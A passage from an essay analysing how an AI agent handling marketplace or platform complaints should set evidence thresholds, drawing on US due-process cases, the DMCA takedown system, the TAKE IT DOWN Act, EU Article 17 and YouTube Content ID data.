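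Matteson (2018), in *Unfair Misuse*, describes the incentive with a made-up politician who files a copyright complaint about a critical video two weeks before an election. Under US law, the video then stays offline for ten to fourteen days, even if the person who posted it objects. The election is over by the time the video can return, so the politician gets what he wants without having to win the copyright dispute.

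Checking claims makes such tactics less attractive, but may not stop them. If a false complaint takes $5 worth of a rival's time and a successful removal earns the rival $300, complaining is profitable whenever the chance of success is above one in sixty, and few checks are reliable enough to keep it below that. False complaints therefore also need a penalty, perhaps a forfeited deposit or the loss of the right to complain again.

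Respondents adjust their behavior too. If a listing always stays up until a long review ends, a dishonest seller will demand a review every time and sell fakes in the meantime. A low threshold discourages counterfeiters, but it may also keep honest sellers from listing any product that a competitor could attack. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the best standard of proof depends on this trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging useful conduct, and so on factors almost entirely different from those behind the traditional legal standards. A developer can start with W/(W + M), but should recalculate p from the claims that arrive once people know the rule.

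### Smaller and reversible steps

An interim measure lets the agent act on weaker evidence only if it reduces the harm to the respondent (W) by a larger proportion than it reduces the protection for everyone else. Hiding the lamp for one week instead of three reduces W from $1,500 to $500, but it also prevents only a third as much harm from fakes, about $167, so the threshold stays at 0.75.

Holding shipments is a better option. Suppose the agent keeps taking orders for a week but ships nothing, and a fifth of customers cancel because of the delay. If the lamp is genuine, the shop loses $100. If it is counterfeit, no fakes reach buyers that week, which avoids the same $167 of harm. The threshold falls to 100/267, or about 0.375. At p = 0.7, the agent should hold shipments but not remove the listing.

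A hold and a check also work well together. With shipments on hold, waiting a week for the expert costs an expected $30 instead of $117, so the check is worth $320. The hold also gives a dishonest rival less reason to complain, since the shop keeps most of its sales.

OpenAI's preference for actions that are easy to undo follows the same logic. Under its Model Spec, actions should be proportionate to their purpose, and models should favor steps that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Including non-users matters here because the respondent is often someone the agent doesn't work for. Steps the agent can undo itself are better than steps the user would have to undo. Before doing anything irreversible, the agent should consider saving a backup, doing a dry run and recording how to repair the damage if the plan fails. In the lamp example, the agent would save a copy of the listing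 and record which orders it held and why.

These preferences concern W, and an agent that followed only them would do too little. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should balance them against other objectives, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. In disputes over claims, an agent should also weigh M against them. For example, an agent that leaves up a listing for a dangerous lamp can easily take it down later, but it can't undo a buyer's injury.

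An interim measure also needs an end date. If nobody returns to the dispute, a one-week hold becomes a permanent removal that the agent never had enough evidence to justify. OpenAI requires a time limit on the authority a user gives an agent, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms new terms. A hold could expire the same way, and shipments would resume unless someone had found evidence for a longer hold.

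### How US courts weigh the same costs

Courts have long faced a version of this problem. The leading American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping a disabled worker's benefits. In 1972 a state agency sent Eldridge a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended, gave its reasons, and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied in writing that the agency had one of his conditions wrong, but the agency stopped his payments anyway. He could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first.

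To decide what procedure the government owes someone, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the probable value of more safeguards, and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These roughly match the terms of the lamp calculation. The private interest is like W, and the value of more safeguards is like that of a check. The public interest includes both the cost of the check and part of M, since a hearing before every benefit cutoff would mean paying ineligible people while they waited. However, the Court did no arithmetic, and its test has no formula for combining the parts.

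Eldridge lost. The majority thought disabled workers were usually less desperate than people on welfare, whom an earlier case had entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped. It also thought a hearing would add little accuracy, because medical reports decided most disability cases and recipients could already see their files and answer in writing. Justice Brennan, in a dissent joined by Justice Marshall, disagreed about the hardship. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, he pointed out, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed. The majority judged the procedure by how it worked in most cases, "not the rare exceptions", so one family's losses could not decide the question. An agent that uses an average value of W for every seller also misses unusual hardship. A three-week removal that would barely affect a large shop could bankrupt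 a seller with only one product.

The case also shows that reversal rates can mislead. Officials had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of the decisions, depending on how the parties counted. The higher figure covered only appealed decisions, and recipients could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not always show that the original decision had been unreasonable. A developer who looks at successful appeals against an agent's removals will have the same difficulty, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and a seller who gives up may still have been right.

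In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a dispute between two private people, which is much closer to the rival's complaint about the lamp. John DiGiovanni was suing Brian Doehr for assault and asked a Connecticut court to attach Doehr's house for $75,000, which meant placing a legal claim on it so that the money would be there if DiGiovanni won. His evidence was a sworn statement of five one-sentence paragraphs, ending with his opinion that he had a good case. A judge approved the attachment without hearing from Doehr, who learned of it only after the sheriff had carried it out.

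The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that this violated due process. Doehr could still live in the house, but an attachment makes a house harder to sell or borrow against and can put an existing mortgage into default. The risk of error was high because the judge had seen only "one-sided, self-serving, and conclusory submissions." A longer statement would not have helped much because it would still have given only one side of a fight. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case where it let a seller seize goods before a hearing. In that case, documents could largely settle whether the buyer had fallen behind on payments, the seller already had a legal interest in the goods, and he had to post a bond.

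Because the opponent was now another private person, the U.S. Supreme Court looked mainly at the claimant's interest instead of the government's. DiGiovanni's interest was slight because he had no prior right to the house and did not allege that Doehr was about to sell it or hide his assets. A credible allegation of that kind would have justified attaching the house before a hearing. Connecticut could not object to the expense of an earlier hearing, because it already promised a prompt one after the attachment. That later hearing could not make up for what the owner lost in the meantime.

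The rival's message about the lamp resembles DiGiovanni's statement. It comes from an interested party and offers little support for its conclusion, and nothing suggests that a day's delay would make the problem impossible to fix. An agent that followed the reasoning in *Doehr* would ask the shop's owner before removing the listing. It might act at once if the rival showed that the last 200 lamps were due to ship that night, though even then a hold would probably be enough. Four of the justices also recognized the incentive problem. Connecticut let people sue for double damages over baseless claims, but anyone who settled lost that right. The four justices thought this encouraged claimants to use attachments "as a tactical device to pressure an opponent to capitulate."

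### Whether people deserve a hearing when the answer is clear

Many people think a hearing has value beyond the mistakes it prevents, which are all we have counted so far. Suppose an agent is certain that a seller's lamps are counterfeit, deletes the listing without contacting her, and is right. By the formula, nothing has gone wrong, because the value of a check is zero when p is 1. The seller could still object that the agent took away part of her livelihood without telling her why or letting her respond. On this view, an agent owes people a fair procedure because they are people with something at stake, whether or not their answers would change the result.

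U.S. case law treats hearings both as a basic right and as a way to find the truth. In a 1951 opinion that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Eldridge's case, Justice Frankfurter called the right to be heard before a grievous loss "a principle basic to our society". In *Doehr* the Court quoted the same opinion for a more practical point, that nobody has found a better way to reach the truth than telling people the case against them and letting them answer. If only the practical point mattered, a sufficiently accurate machine could decide cases without hearings.

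One reply is that the formula can take fairness into account if W includes more than money. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) does this for criminal trials by measuring mistakes in "justice costs". Acquitting a guilty person counts as one unit, and convicting an innocent person counts as s units, where s increases with the severity of the undeserved punishment. The threshold for conviction is then s/(s + 1). If every three years in prison adds one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder gives s = 10 and a threshold of about 0.91. Because undeserved punishment is always worse than none, the threshold never falls below one half, so a judge who uses it never convicts someone who is more likely innocent than guilty.

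An agent's developer could do something similar. If taking down an honest seller's product is an injustice as well as a $1,500 loss, the developer might double W to $3,000. This raises the lamp's threshold from 0.75 to about 0.86, which better protects honest sellers, and it makes the value judgment visible to anyone who wants to dispute it.

But it doesn't answer the seller whose lamps really were counterfeit. Günther assigns no penalty to a correct finding, so a correct decision scores the same with or without a fair hearing. Raising W changes how sure the agent must be before it acts, but not how it treats people once it is sure.

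The calculation can also include a cost, H, for acting against someone without hearing them, whether or not the claim is true. The expected cost of acting without hearing them is then (1 − p)W + H, and the threshold becomes (W + H)/(W + M). For the lamp, an H of $100 raises the threshold to 0.8. An H of $500, which equals M, raises it to 1, so no amount of evidence would justify removing the lamp without asking the seller first.

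Someone who believes in a right to be heard may still object that any finite H is outweighed when M is large enough, and a right isn't supposed to be outweighed that way. *Doehr* suggests a partial answer. In urgent cases, the hearing may come after the action, but the respondent still gets one. An agent could likewise always give notice, reasons and a chance to reply, and weigh the harms only to decide whether it must wait for the reply before acting. Sending a message takes an agent almost no effort, so the two views will usually lead to the same behavior. They differ most when notice itself would do harm, for example by prompting a thief to destroy the evidence.

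The seller's reply must also be able to change the agent's decision. In Eldridge's case, the U.S. Supreme Court described due process as a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". An agent that invites her reply but acts without reading it gives her neither the accuracy nor the respect that a hearing is supposed to provide.

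## Removing first and hearing objections later

Under section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts other people's material removes an item after receiving a formally complete copyright complaint about it. The person who posted the item can object only afterwards.

Section 512 covers only copyright, so it would not govern a complaint that a lamp is counterfeit, which is a trademark matter. But many hosts use the same procedure for trademark complaints and even for abusive posts, and a marketplace could easily use it for the lamp.

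### From notice to restoration

The procedure starts when the claimant sends a written notice to the contact the host has registered for complaints. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the notice must include a signature, the claimant's contact details, the name of the copyrighted work, and enough information to find the material the claimant wants removed. The claimant must also state that the notice is accurate, that they have authority to act for the copyright owner, and that they believe in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use.

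Only the statement about authority is under penalty of perjury. Someone who falsely claims to represent a record company therefore risks prosecution for perjury, but a genuine representative who reports the wrong video does not. The claimant doesn't have to attach evidence. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a claimant can send a notice without a lawyer or a registered copyright, though the owner of a US work must register it before suing.

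The host must then remove the material "expeditiously". The law sets no specific deadline, but the U.S. Copyright Office expects large hosts to act faster than small ones. The host must also take reasonable steps to tell the poster about the removal, and the poster can reply with a counter-notice. The host forwards the counter-notice to the claimant and restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the claimant reports that they have sued the poster to stop the infringement.

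| | Claimant's notice | Respondent's counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The copyrighted work and the material to remove | The removed material and where it was |
| Belief about the dispute | The use is unauthorized (not sworn) | The removal was a mistake (sworn) |
| Other commitments | Sworn authority to act for the owner | Name, address and phone number, and consent to be sued in federal court |
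| Effect | Prompt removal | Restoration after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant sues |

The respondent thus takes the greater legal risk, by swearing to a belief that the claimant only has to state.

Suppose a marketplace handles the complaint about the lamp this way. Even if the seller sends a perfect counter-notice within the hour, the listing stays down for two to almost three weeks, and the seller loses $1,000 to $1,400 in profit. Nobody examines the lamp during that time. If the rival doesn't sue, the listing comes back, even if the lamp is a fake and the rival couldn't afford a lawsuit. In copyright disputes, a cheaper tribunal can hear claims of up to $30,000, but taking part is voluntary.

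A host can't safely ignore a notice that identifies the work, the material and the sender but lacks a signature or one of the required statements. The host must first try to contact the sender or help the sender complete the notice. An agent could adopt this rule for any kind of claim, because an honest person who doesn't know the form may still have a valid complaint.

### Why hosts comply

The U.S. Copyright Office notes that hosts are not obliged to obey takedown notices. They usually do because section 512 offers them a safe harbor, which protects them from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement. To keep it, a host must respond promptly to valid notices and meet other conditions, such as having a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A host that removes material in good faith also owes the poster nothing, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as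 long as the host follows the steps for notifying the poster and restoring the material.

A host that correctly rejects a notice owes no damages, because there was no infringement. But if it is wrong, it may have to pay, and it gains little from taking that risk. The safe harbor reduces the host's own cost of a wrongful action (W in the evidence threshold) to almost nothing. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a marketplace $50 in lost commission, while leaving an infringing listing up exposes it to $5,000 in damages. Its threshold is then 50/5,050, or about 1%. The 75% threshold for the lamp included the seller's loss, which the marketplace can leave out because it doesn't bear it.

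Removal rates are consistent with this incentive. *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) reports that Google acted on 97.5% of requests in 2011 and 2012, and that Bing acted on 99.77% in late 2018. These rates would also be reasonable if nearly every request were valid, so they don't prove that hosts remove too much. But Twitter acted on only 74% in late 2015, which suggests that a large host could turn down many requests and stay in business.

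### The penalty for false notices

Section 512(f) is meant to deter false claims. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages this causes, including legal fees. The same rule applies to false counter-notices.

The leading case on what "knowingly" means is the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015). In February 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video on YouTube of her young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had an assistant search YouTube for his songs every day. The assistant checked whether the song was recognizable and the focus of the video, then added Lenz's video to a notice listing more than 200 videos. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism,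 news reporting and teaching.

YouTube told Lenz on June 5 that it had removed the video. She sent a counter-notice two days later, but Universal objected that she had not properly acknowledged the penalty of perjury. Lenz then found lawyers who would work for free, sent a second counter-notice, and got the video back in mid-July, almost six weeks after its removal.

She sued under section 512(f). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that fair use is a use the law authorizes, so a claimant must consider it before stating that the law does not permit the use. This helped respondents, but the court also held that liability depends on what the claimant actually believed. A claimant is not liable for an honest mistake, however unreasonable, and judges are "in no position to dispute the copyright holder's belief" if it is sincere. Claimants who only pretend to have considered fair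 use can still be liable. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the assistant's review had been enough.

Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. He reasoned that Universal knew it had not considered fair use, so it knew it had no basis for its statement, and that this should count as a knowing misrepresentation. His rule would suit claims sent by software better than the majority's rule would, because it is hard to say what a program sincerely believes, but its records can show whether it ran a check.

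Randazza (2016) objects in *Lenz v. Universal* that a claimant now has to consider fair use but faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Respondents have won mainly when the abuse was blatant. In 2004 a federal court found that the voting machine maker Diebold had knowingly misused copyright notices to suppress embarrassing material. In another case, the group Straight Pride UK answered a blogger's questions about its views on gay rights, then sent copyright notices to have his posts about the interview removed. The blogger and his host sued and won, but only after the group failed to defend itself in court.

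A penalty of this kind would only weakly deter the rival who complains about the lamp. The seller would have to pay for a lawsuit over a loss of about $1,500 and then prove what the rival was thinking. If the rival instead had to put down a deposit and lost it when the claim proved false, the seller wouldn't need that proof.

### How often notices were wrong

The two largest studies of faulty notices cover 2011 to 2015, before language models could write convincing complaints. They are useful as history, but their error rates should not be treated as current.

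In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from 108.3 million that a public archive had collected between May and October 2013. Each request covers one item, and a single notice can contain many requests. The researchers and a team of law students compared by hand the work named in each request with the material targeted for removal.

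Urban and colleagues found that 28.4% of the requests raised clear questions about their validity, though any of these requests might have proved valid on closer inspection. News reports often rounded the figure to 30%, and some wrongly took it to mean that 30% of requests were false. About 15% of all requests might not have met the law's formal requirements, for instance because they did not properly identify the work. The study also found that 7.3% targeted possible fair uses and 2.3% concerned matters outside copyright. Some requests raised more than one question.

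Clear errors were rarer. In 4.2% of requests, the material had nothing to do with the work the claimant named. For example, a British music industry group claimed infringement of the singer Usher's work but targeted a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. Across the whole archive, that rate would amount to about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months.

Almost all the requests (99.8%) concerned links in Google's main search engine, so they may not represent what other companies receive. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* makes this objection to the news reports. Google did help pay for the research, but Urban and colleagues disclosed this and said that no funder had influenced or reviewed it. They also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where the targeted material was no longer available, which made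 errors harder to find.

People also made mistakes without automation. In a separate sample of about 1,700 requests to Google's image search, where most claimants were individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of these requests, but without hers the figure was still 37%. Karaganis explained in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* that people made more errors on average than automated senders. In his view, automation was harmful because it produced so many requests that hardly anyone could look at the material.

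Seng, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, used software to check about 3.3 million notices that Google received from 2011 to 2015. On average over those years, 5.5% of notices contained at least one complaint that did not describe the copyrighted work, and 9.8% contained at least one that listed nothing to remove. Signatures and the required statements were almost never missing. In 2012, about 0.04% of notices lacked a signature and 0.02% lacked a statement of good faith.

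This is probably because Google's online form required claimants to tick the boxes for those statements before it would accept a notice. Claimants could tick a box without knowing anything about the case, so the statements were the least informative part of a notice even though they were the most reliably included. However, an empty complaint isn't a false accusation. Seng suggests that some senders deleted doubtful links at the last moment and left the rest of the complaint in place, which would be a sign of care.

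Most of the empty complaints, including 98% of those sent in 2015, came from large organizations in Google's program for trusted senders, which lets them submit requests in bulk. Google had removed two members in 2012 for repeated inaccuracy. Seng proposes a similar penalty for all careless claimants, whose notices would go into a slower queue. An agent could do the same with little effort by recording how each claimant's earlier complaints turned out, as long as it could recognize repeat claimants.

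### Why counter-notices are rare

Errors in notices matter more because the people whose material is targeted seldom seem to object. The hosts Urban and colleagues interviewed said counter-notices were impractical and seldom used, and the researchers found no sign of any in either sample. The samples are weak evidence, because a search engine that removes a link has no duty under section 512 to tell the website's owner. The interviews also covered companies that host material, which do have that duty.

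The form would discourage many people because it requires respondents to give a name and address that go to the claimant, swear under penalty of perjury, and agree to be sued in federal court. Someone who posted a family video may well decide that it isn't worth the risk, while the operator of a pirate site abroad may sign readily because a US court will have trouble reaching them. An agent that treats silence as an admission would therefore misjudge many honest respondents.

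Matteson would let respondents answer before material comes down, and would keep it up if they swore that it did not infringe. Urban and colleagues would still have material removed first, but would abolish the waiting period before restoration and make claimants swear that their accusations are accurate. Matteson's proposal would do more for honest respondents, but it would also let a dishonest one keep infringing material online by swearing falsely, and the claimant would then have to sue.

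### What the system does well

Notice and takedown gives someone whose work has been copied a remedy within days, at almost no cost. The alternative is a federal lawsuit, which few photographers or small record labels could afford for each copy. Even critics such as Randazza accept that most notices appear legitimate. In the sample of search requests, about 70% targeted sites for sharing or finding files, where infringement is common.

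The system also made it possible to run a site built on users' posts. Hosts told Urban and colleagues that they could not operate without the safe harbor, because damages for copyright infringement can be large enough to destroy a company. Most hosts in the study received few notices and still had people read them, and the procedure worked reasonably well for these hosts.

This approach came under the most strain where there were the most requests. Google received about 565 million removal requests in 2015, according to Seng. Spending one minute on each would have occupied about 4,700 people full-time for a year, and judging fair use in a difficult case would have taken longer than a minute.

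### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

A newer US law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, applies the same order of events to a more urgent harm, the publication of intimate images without the consent of the person shown. It also covers realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

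A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. None of this has to be stated under penalty of perjury. The Act doesn't require platforms to offer a counter-notice, and it has no equivalent of section 512(f) for false requests. As with copyright, a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected.

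The case for removing intimate images quickly is strong. People can copy an image thousands of times in a day, and no later ruling can make viewers forget it. Removing a lawful image for a week usually does much less harm. If wrongly removing an image does $200 worth of harm and wrongly leaving one up does $20,000, removal is justified once the claim has about a 1% chance of being true. The marketplace's threshold for copyright complaints is just as low, but it leaves out the respondent's losses, which this one includes. The claimant is also a better witness than Universal was, because people usually know whether they agreed to have their own image published.

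While the bill was before Congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that 48 hours would leave platforms too little time to check requests, that they would remove lawful material to be safe, and that people could use false requests to silence critics. An adult performer could also lose income if someone falsely reported images that she had chosen to publish. The low threshold does not resolve these objections, because it is based on the assumption that the image is intimate. Anyone who opens a news photograph of a politician can see that it is not.

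Urgency doesn't explain why US law lacks a counter-notice process, because a platform could remove an image first and hear the other side the following week. EU law gives users a way to complain about a removal. A US platform can choose to offer an appeal, and an AI agent working for the platform could invite the person who posted the image to reply while the image stays down.

The proposed NO FAKES Act would extend removal on notice to unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. These claims are harder to judge from a form because the bill exempts uses such as news, satire and parody. A claimant who knows she never approved an imitation of her voice may still be wrong that it is unlawful.

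### What an agent would learn from this model

A developer could easily build an agent that follows section 512. It would check that a complaint was complete, ask for anything missing, remove the material, notify the person who posted it and restore it on schedule. The agent would be fast and hard to talk into exceptions. It could have told Lenz within seconds that her first counter-notice lacked a sworn statement.

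But the agent would also learn to treat a complete form as sufficient reason to act. A complete form is as weak a sign of truth as a confident tone, especially now that anyone can use a language model to fill in every field. Training on past decisions could make this worse. If a host had granted 97.5% of requests, an agent that granted every request without reading it would match the host's decisions 97.5% of the time and look highly accurate.

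An agent also has less excuse than Google had in 2015 for not checking each link. It can open the link and see that the file is a film and not a song, which would catch many of the obvious mismatches that Urban and colleagues found. It still couldn't settle a close question of fair use or tell from a photograph whether a lamp is genuine, so for those claims it would need to hear from the respondent.

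Section 512 lets hosts leave disputed claims undecided because a federal court can decide them later, if the claimant sues. No court will review most of an agent's decisions. When a shop's agent freezes a customer's refund because of a well-formed complaint, perhaps nobody else will ever consider whether the complaint is true. A developer who wants the agent to check only the complaint's form therefore has to name a person who will check the rest, and give the customer a way to reach that person.

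## Reviewing before blocking: Article 17 of the EU copyright directive

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large upload sites screen what users post, often before anyone else can see it. The article also forbids these sites to block lawful material and entitles users to have a person review a block they dispute. So the platform, unlike a US host, has to decide whether a disputed complaint is true.

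### Three duties that conflict

Article 17 applies to for-profit services for which a main purpose is to store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users and give the public access to it. YouTube is the best-known example. *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2022) quotes the full definition, which excludes online marketplaces, nonprofit encyclopedias and sites for sharing open-source software. The complaint about the lamp would fall outside Article 17 even if it concerned copyright, but a marketplace or an agent's developer could adopt the same procedure voluntarily.

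The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) makes these platforms directly liable when users upload copyrighted work without permission. Under Article 17(4), a platform avoids liability if it shows that it made its best efforts to get a license and to keep specific works off the site once rightholders (the owners of copyright and related rights) had supplied the necessary information. It must also have acted quickly on well-supported notices and tried to stop the same works from returning. A service less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million only has to seek licenses and respond to notices, unless it has more than 5 million visitors a month.

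A large platform can meet these duties only with a filter, which is software that compares each upload with reference copies of protected works. But under Article 17(7), cooperation with rightholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable, and users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, a comparison of national laws by a group that campaigns for users' rights, observes that filters are good at identifying works but cannot determine how an upload uses them. A film review and a pirated copy may contain the same 30 seconds of film, so a filter will block both or let both through, depending on how strict it is.

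Article 17(9) deals with the mistakes that remain. Rightholders must "duly justify" their requests for removal, so a bare assertion should not be enough. The platform must handle users' complaints without undue delay, and a human must review any decision to block or remove content. Users can also take the dispute to an impartial body outside the platform or to a court. The directive also bars platforms from identifying users except as EU privacy law allows, whereas a US counter-notice gives the claimant the user's name and address.

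### Why later restoration is not enough

Poland asked the Court of Justice in 2019 to strike down the filtering duties, arguing that they forced platforms to monitor everything users uploaded without protecting free expression.

The Court of Justice of the EU agreed with part of Poland's argument. It held that the duties in practice require automatic filtering, that this restricts free expression, and that the EU's lawmakers are responsible for the restriction because it follows directly from the liability they created. But it dismissed Poland's case in April 2022 because it found the directive contained enough safeguards to make the restriction proportionate.

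One of those safeguards is the ban on measures that block lawful content at upload. The court treated the complaint procedure as an additional safeguard for cases where platforms block lawful content despite the ban. This settled a dispute between governments, some of which had argued that platforms could block every match as long as they restored lawful uploads afterwards. COMMUNIA reads the judgment as a clear rejection of that view. Restoring an upload a month later does little good if its value depends on timing, as with a parody of current news.

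The court also ruled that a platform does not have to block an upload if it would need to assess the content independently to find it unlawful. It accepted that rightholders may sometimes have to notify the platform after publication because the infringement would not otherwise be discovered. A platform can therefore use a filter to block an exact copy of a film, but it does not have to decide whether a remix counts as pastiche.

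In *Article 17*, a June 2024 assessment on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the copyright researcher Paul Keller explains that the duty to leave lawful uploads alone now prevails when it conflicts with the duty to keep infringing works off the site. This is because sites must achieve the first but need only make best efforts at the second. The court left it to national lawmakers to ensure a fair balance, but few have specified how a filter should tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

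### Germany's presumption

Germany's 2021 act on the copyright liability of upload platforms, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz*, is one of the most detailed implementations of Article 17. It presumes that certain uploads are lawful, and platforms that use automated tools must leave these online until a complaint about them has been decided.

An upload qualifies if it meets three conditions. It must use less than half of any work by someone else, although it may include whole images. It must combine that material with something else. And either the use must be minor or the user must state that the law permits it. A minor use is one that earns little or no money and uses no more than 15 seconds of a film or soundtrack, 160 characters of a text, or 125 kilobytes of an image.

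For a three-minute song, the rules work out as follows.

| Upload | Presumed lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Private holiday video with 12 seconds of the song | Yes | Short, mixed with the user's own footage, and not commercial |
| Video review with 40 seconds of the song | Only if the user flags it as lawful | Under half the song, but over 15 seconds |
| Company advertisement with 12 seconds of the song | Only if the user flags it as lawful | Short, but commercial |
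| The same 12 seconds with nothing added | No | Not combined with other content |
| The whole song over the user's own photographs | No | More than half the song |

Specht-Riemenschneider, a legal scholar at the University of Bonn, stressed in an opinion for the German parliament that these limits create only a temporary presumption that an upload is legal, which a rightholder can rebut. The government argued in a Bundestag paper on the bill that uploads within the limits give enough indication of a permitted use to justify leaving them up in the meantime.

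Under German law, when a filter is about to block an upload that exceeds the limits for minor use, the platform has to tell the uploader who wants it blocked, explain that publishing it requires a legal exception, and let the uploader flag it as covered by one. If the filter finds the match only after publication, the upload is presumed lawful for 48 hours to give the uploader time to respond. Under these rules, Stephanie Lenz's video of her dancing children could have stayed up during a review if she had flagged it, though it might still have turned out to be unlawful.

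The platform must also notify the rightholder at once that it is leaving the upload online. If the rightholder complains and gives reasons, the platform has to inform everyone involved, let them all respond, and decide within a week. Impartial humans must make the decision. This procedure covers all five elements of due process, apart from an explicit duty to explain the decision. Both sides can also go to an outside dispute body or a court.

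The act also changes the platform's liability. While a complaint is pending, the platform is not liable for leaving a presumably lawful upload online. This protection ends after a week, which gives the platform a reason to decide on time. After the decision, it owes damages only if it was at fault in how it ran the procedure, although a court can still order it to remove the upload. Unlike a US host, a German platform can therefore avoid damages without removing the upload, as long as it reviews the complaint properly. It must also pay authors for the presumably lawful uses, which reduces their losses from a week's delay.

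Two exceptions let rightholders act faster. A trusted rightholder can have an upload blocked immediately, while the complaint is pending, by declaring that a person has checked it, that the presumption is wrong, and that leaving the upload online would significantly harm the work's commercial value. If the rightholder asks in advance, the presumption also does not apply to a film or broadcast until after its first public showing. A live football match loses most of its value within two hours, so a one-week review would come too late.

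Everyone who can misuse the procedure faces a penalty:

- **False owners.** Someone who repeatedly claims another person's work, or a work in the public domain, loses access to the blocking procedures for a reasonable period. Even one such claim, if deliberate or careless, makes the claimant liable to the user and the platform for the damage.
- **Trusted rightholders.** Those who repeatedly demand immediate blocking without good grounds lose that privilege for a time.
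- **Users.** Those who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly lose the ability to flag.
- **Platforms.** A users' association can seek a court order against a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads.

The penalty for careless claims is much stricter than the US rule, under which claimants are not liable for sincere mistakes. But the penalty covers only false claims of ownership, so a record company that owns a song owes no damages under this provision if it demands the removal of an obvious parody.

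### Countries without a safeguard before blocking

Most EU members did far less. In 2024, COMMUNIA counted five countries with specific rules to stop filters from blocking lawful uploads: Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Germany and Sweden. Another 19 had largely copied the directive's wording and left platforms to work out what it required.

The five countries set different rules. Austria, like Germany, protects small excerpts and lets users flag their uploads. Czech law allows automated blocking only of content that is identical or equivalent to the protected work, and it defines both terms. Sweden requires a high probability of infringement but does not explain how to measure it. Bulgaria simply forbids blocking lawful content. The German and Czech rules are the easiest to turn into software because a program can check the length of a clip or compare two files. The Swedish standard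 is closer to an evidence threshold and would suit a system that can produce reliable probabilities.

Italy, Spain and Lithuania required disputed uploads to stay offline until the complaint was resolved. They had passed these laws before the 2022 judgment and had not changed them by the time COMMUNIA compared the national laws. An honest user in Spain therefore had to wait for the review to end before the video could go back online, while in Germany it could stay online during the review.

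Penalties for platforms were also inconsistent. Austria can fine a platform that blocks lawful uploads "systematically and to a considerable extent", and Swedish users can claim damages. Czech law lets a consumer organization ask for a ban on the whole service, which COMMUNIA considers disproportionate because it would silence every other user. If a platform faces no penalty for blocking lawful uploads but may be sued for leaving infringing ones online, it has much the same incentive to block as a US host, whatever Article 17(7) requires.

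### What happens to YouTube's claims

The best data on automated claims comes from YouTube. Its Content ID system compares uploads with reference files from approved rightholders and automatically makes a claim when it finds a match. The rightholder can block the video, track its audience, or collect its advertising revenue.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that only 4,454 rightholders used Content ID that year, but they accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube. In over 90% of claims, they took the advertising revenue and left the video up. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes.

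"Won" has an unusual meaning here, because a dispute goes first to the claimant. According to YouTube, the claimant has 30 days to drop the claim or reinstate it, after which the claim lapses. An uploader whose dispute fails can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal removal request. YouTube does not decide who owns a work or holds a license, because it is "not a court of law". A successful dispute may therefore show that the claim was wrong, or only that the claimant did not think it worth defending. A failed dispute shows that the claimant, who has a stake in the outcome, disagreed. An agent that handled the lamp this way would forward the seller's invoices to the rival and ask whether the rival still wanted the listing removed.

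Few uploaders appeal when a claimant rejects their dispute. In the second half of 2023, they appealed only 6% of the 1.4 million rejected disputes, although more than half of all appeals in that period succeeded. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the others might not have done as well. Still, some of the 1.3 million disputes that uploaders didn't appeal would probably have succeeded.

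A single error can also affect many channels. One news channel gave Content ID a reference file that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. The system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

### Few errors or few objections

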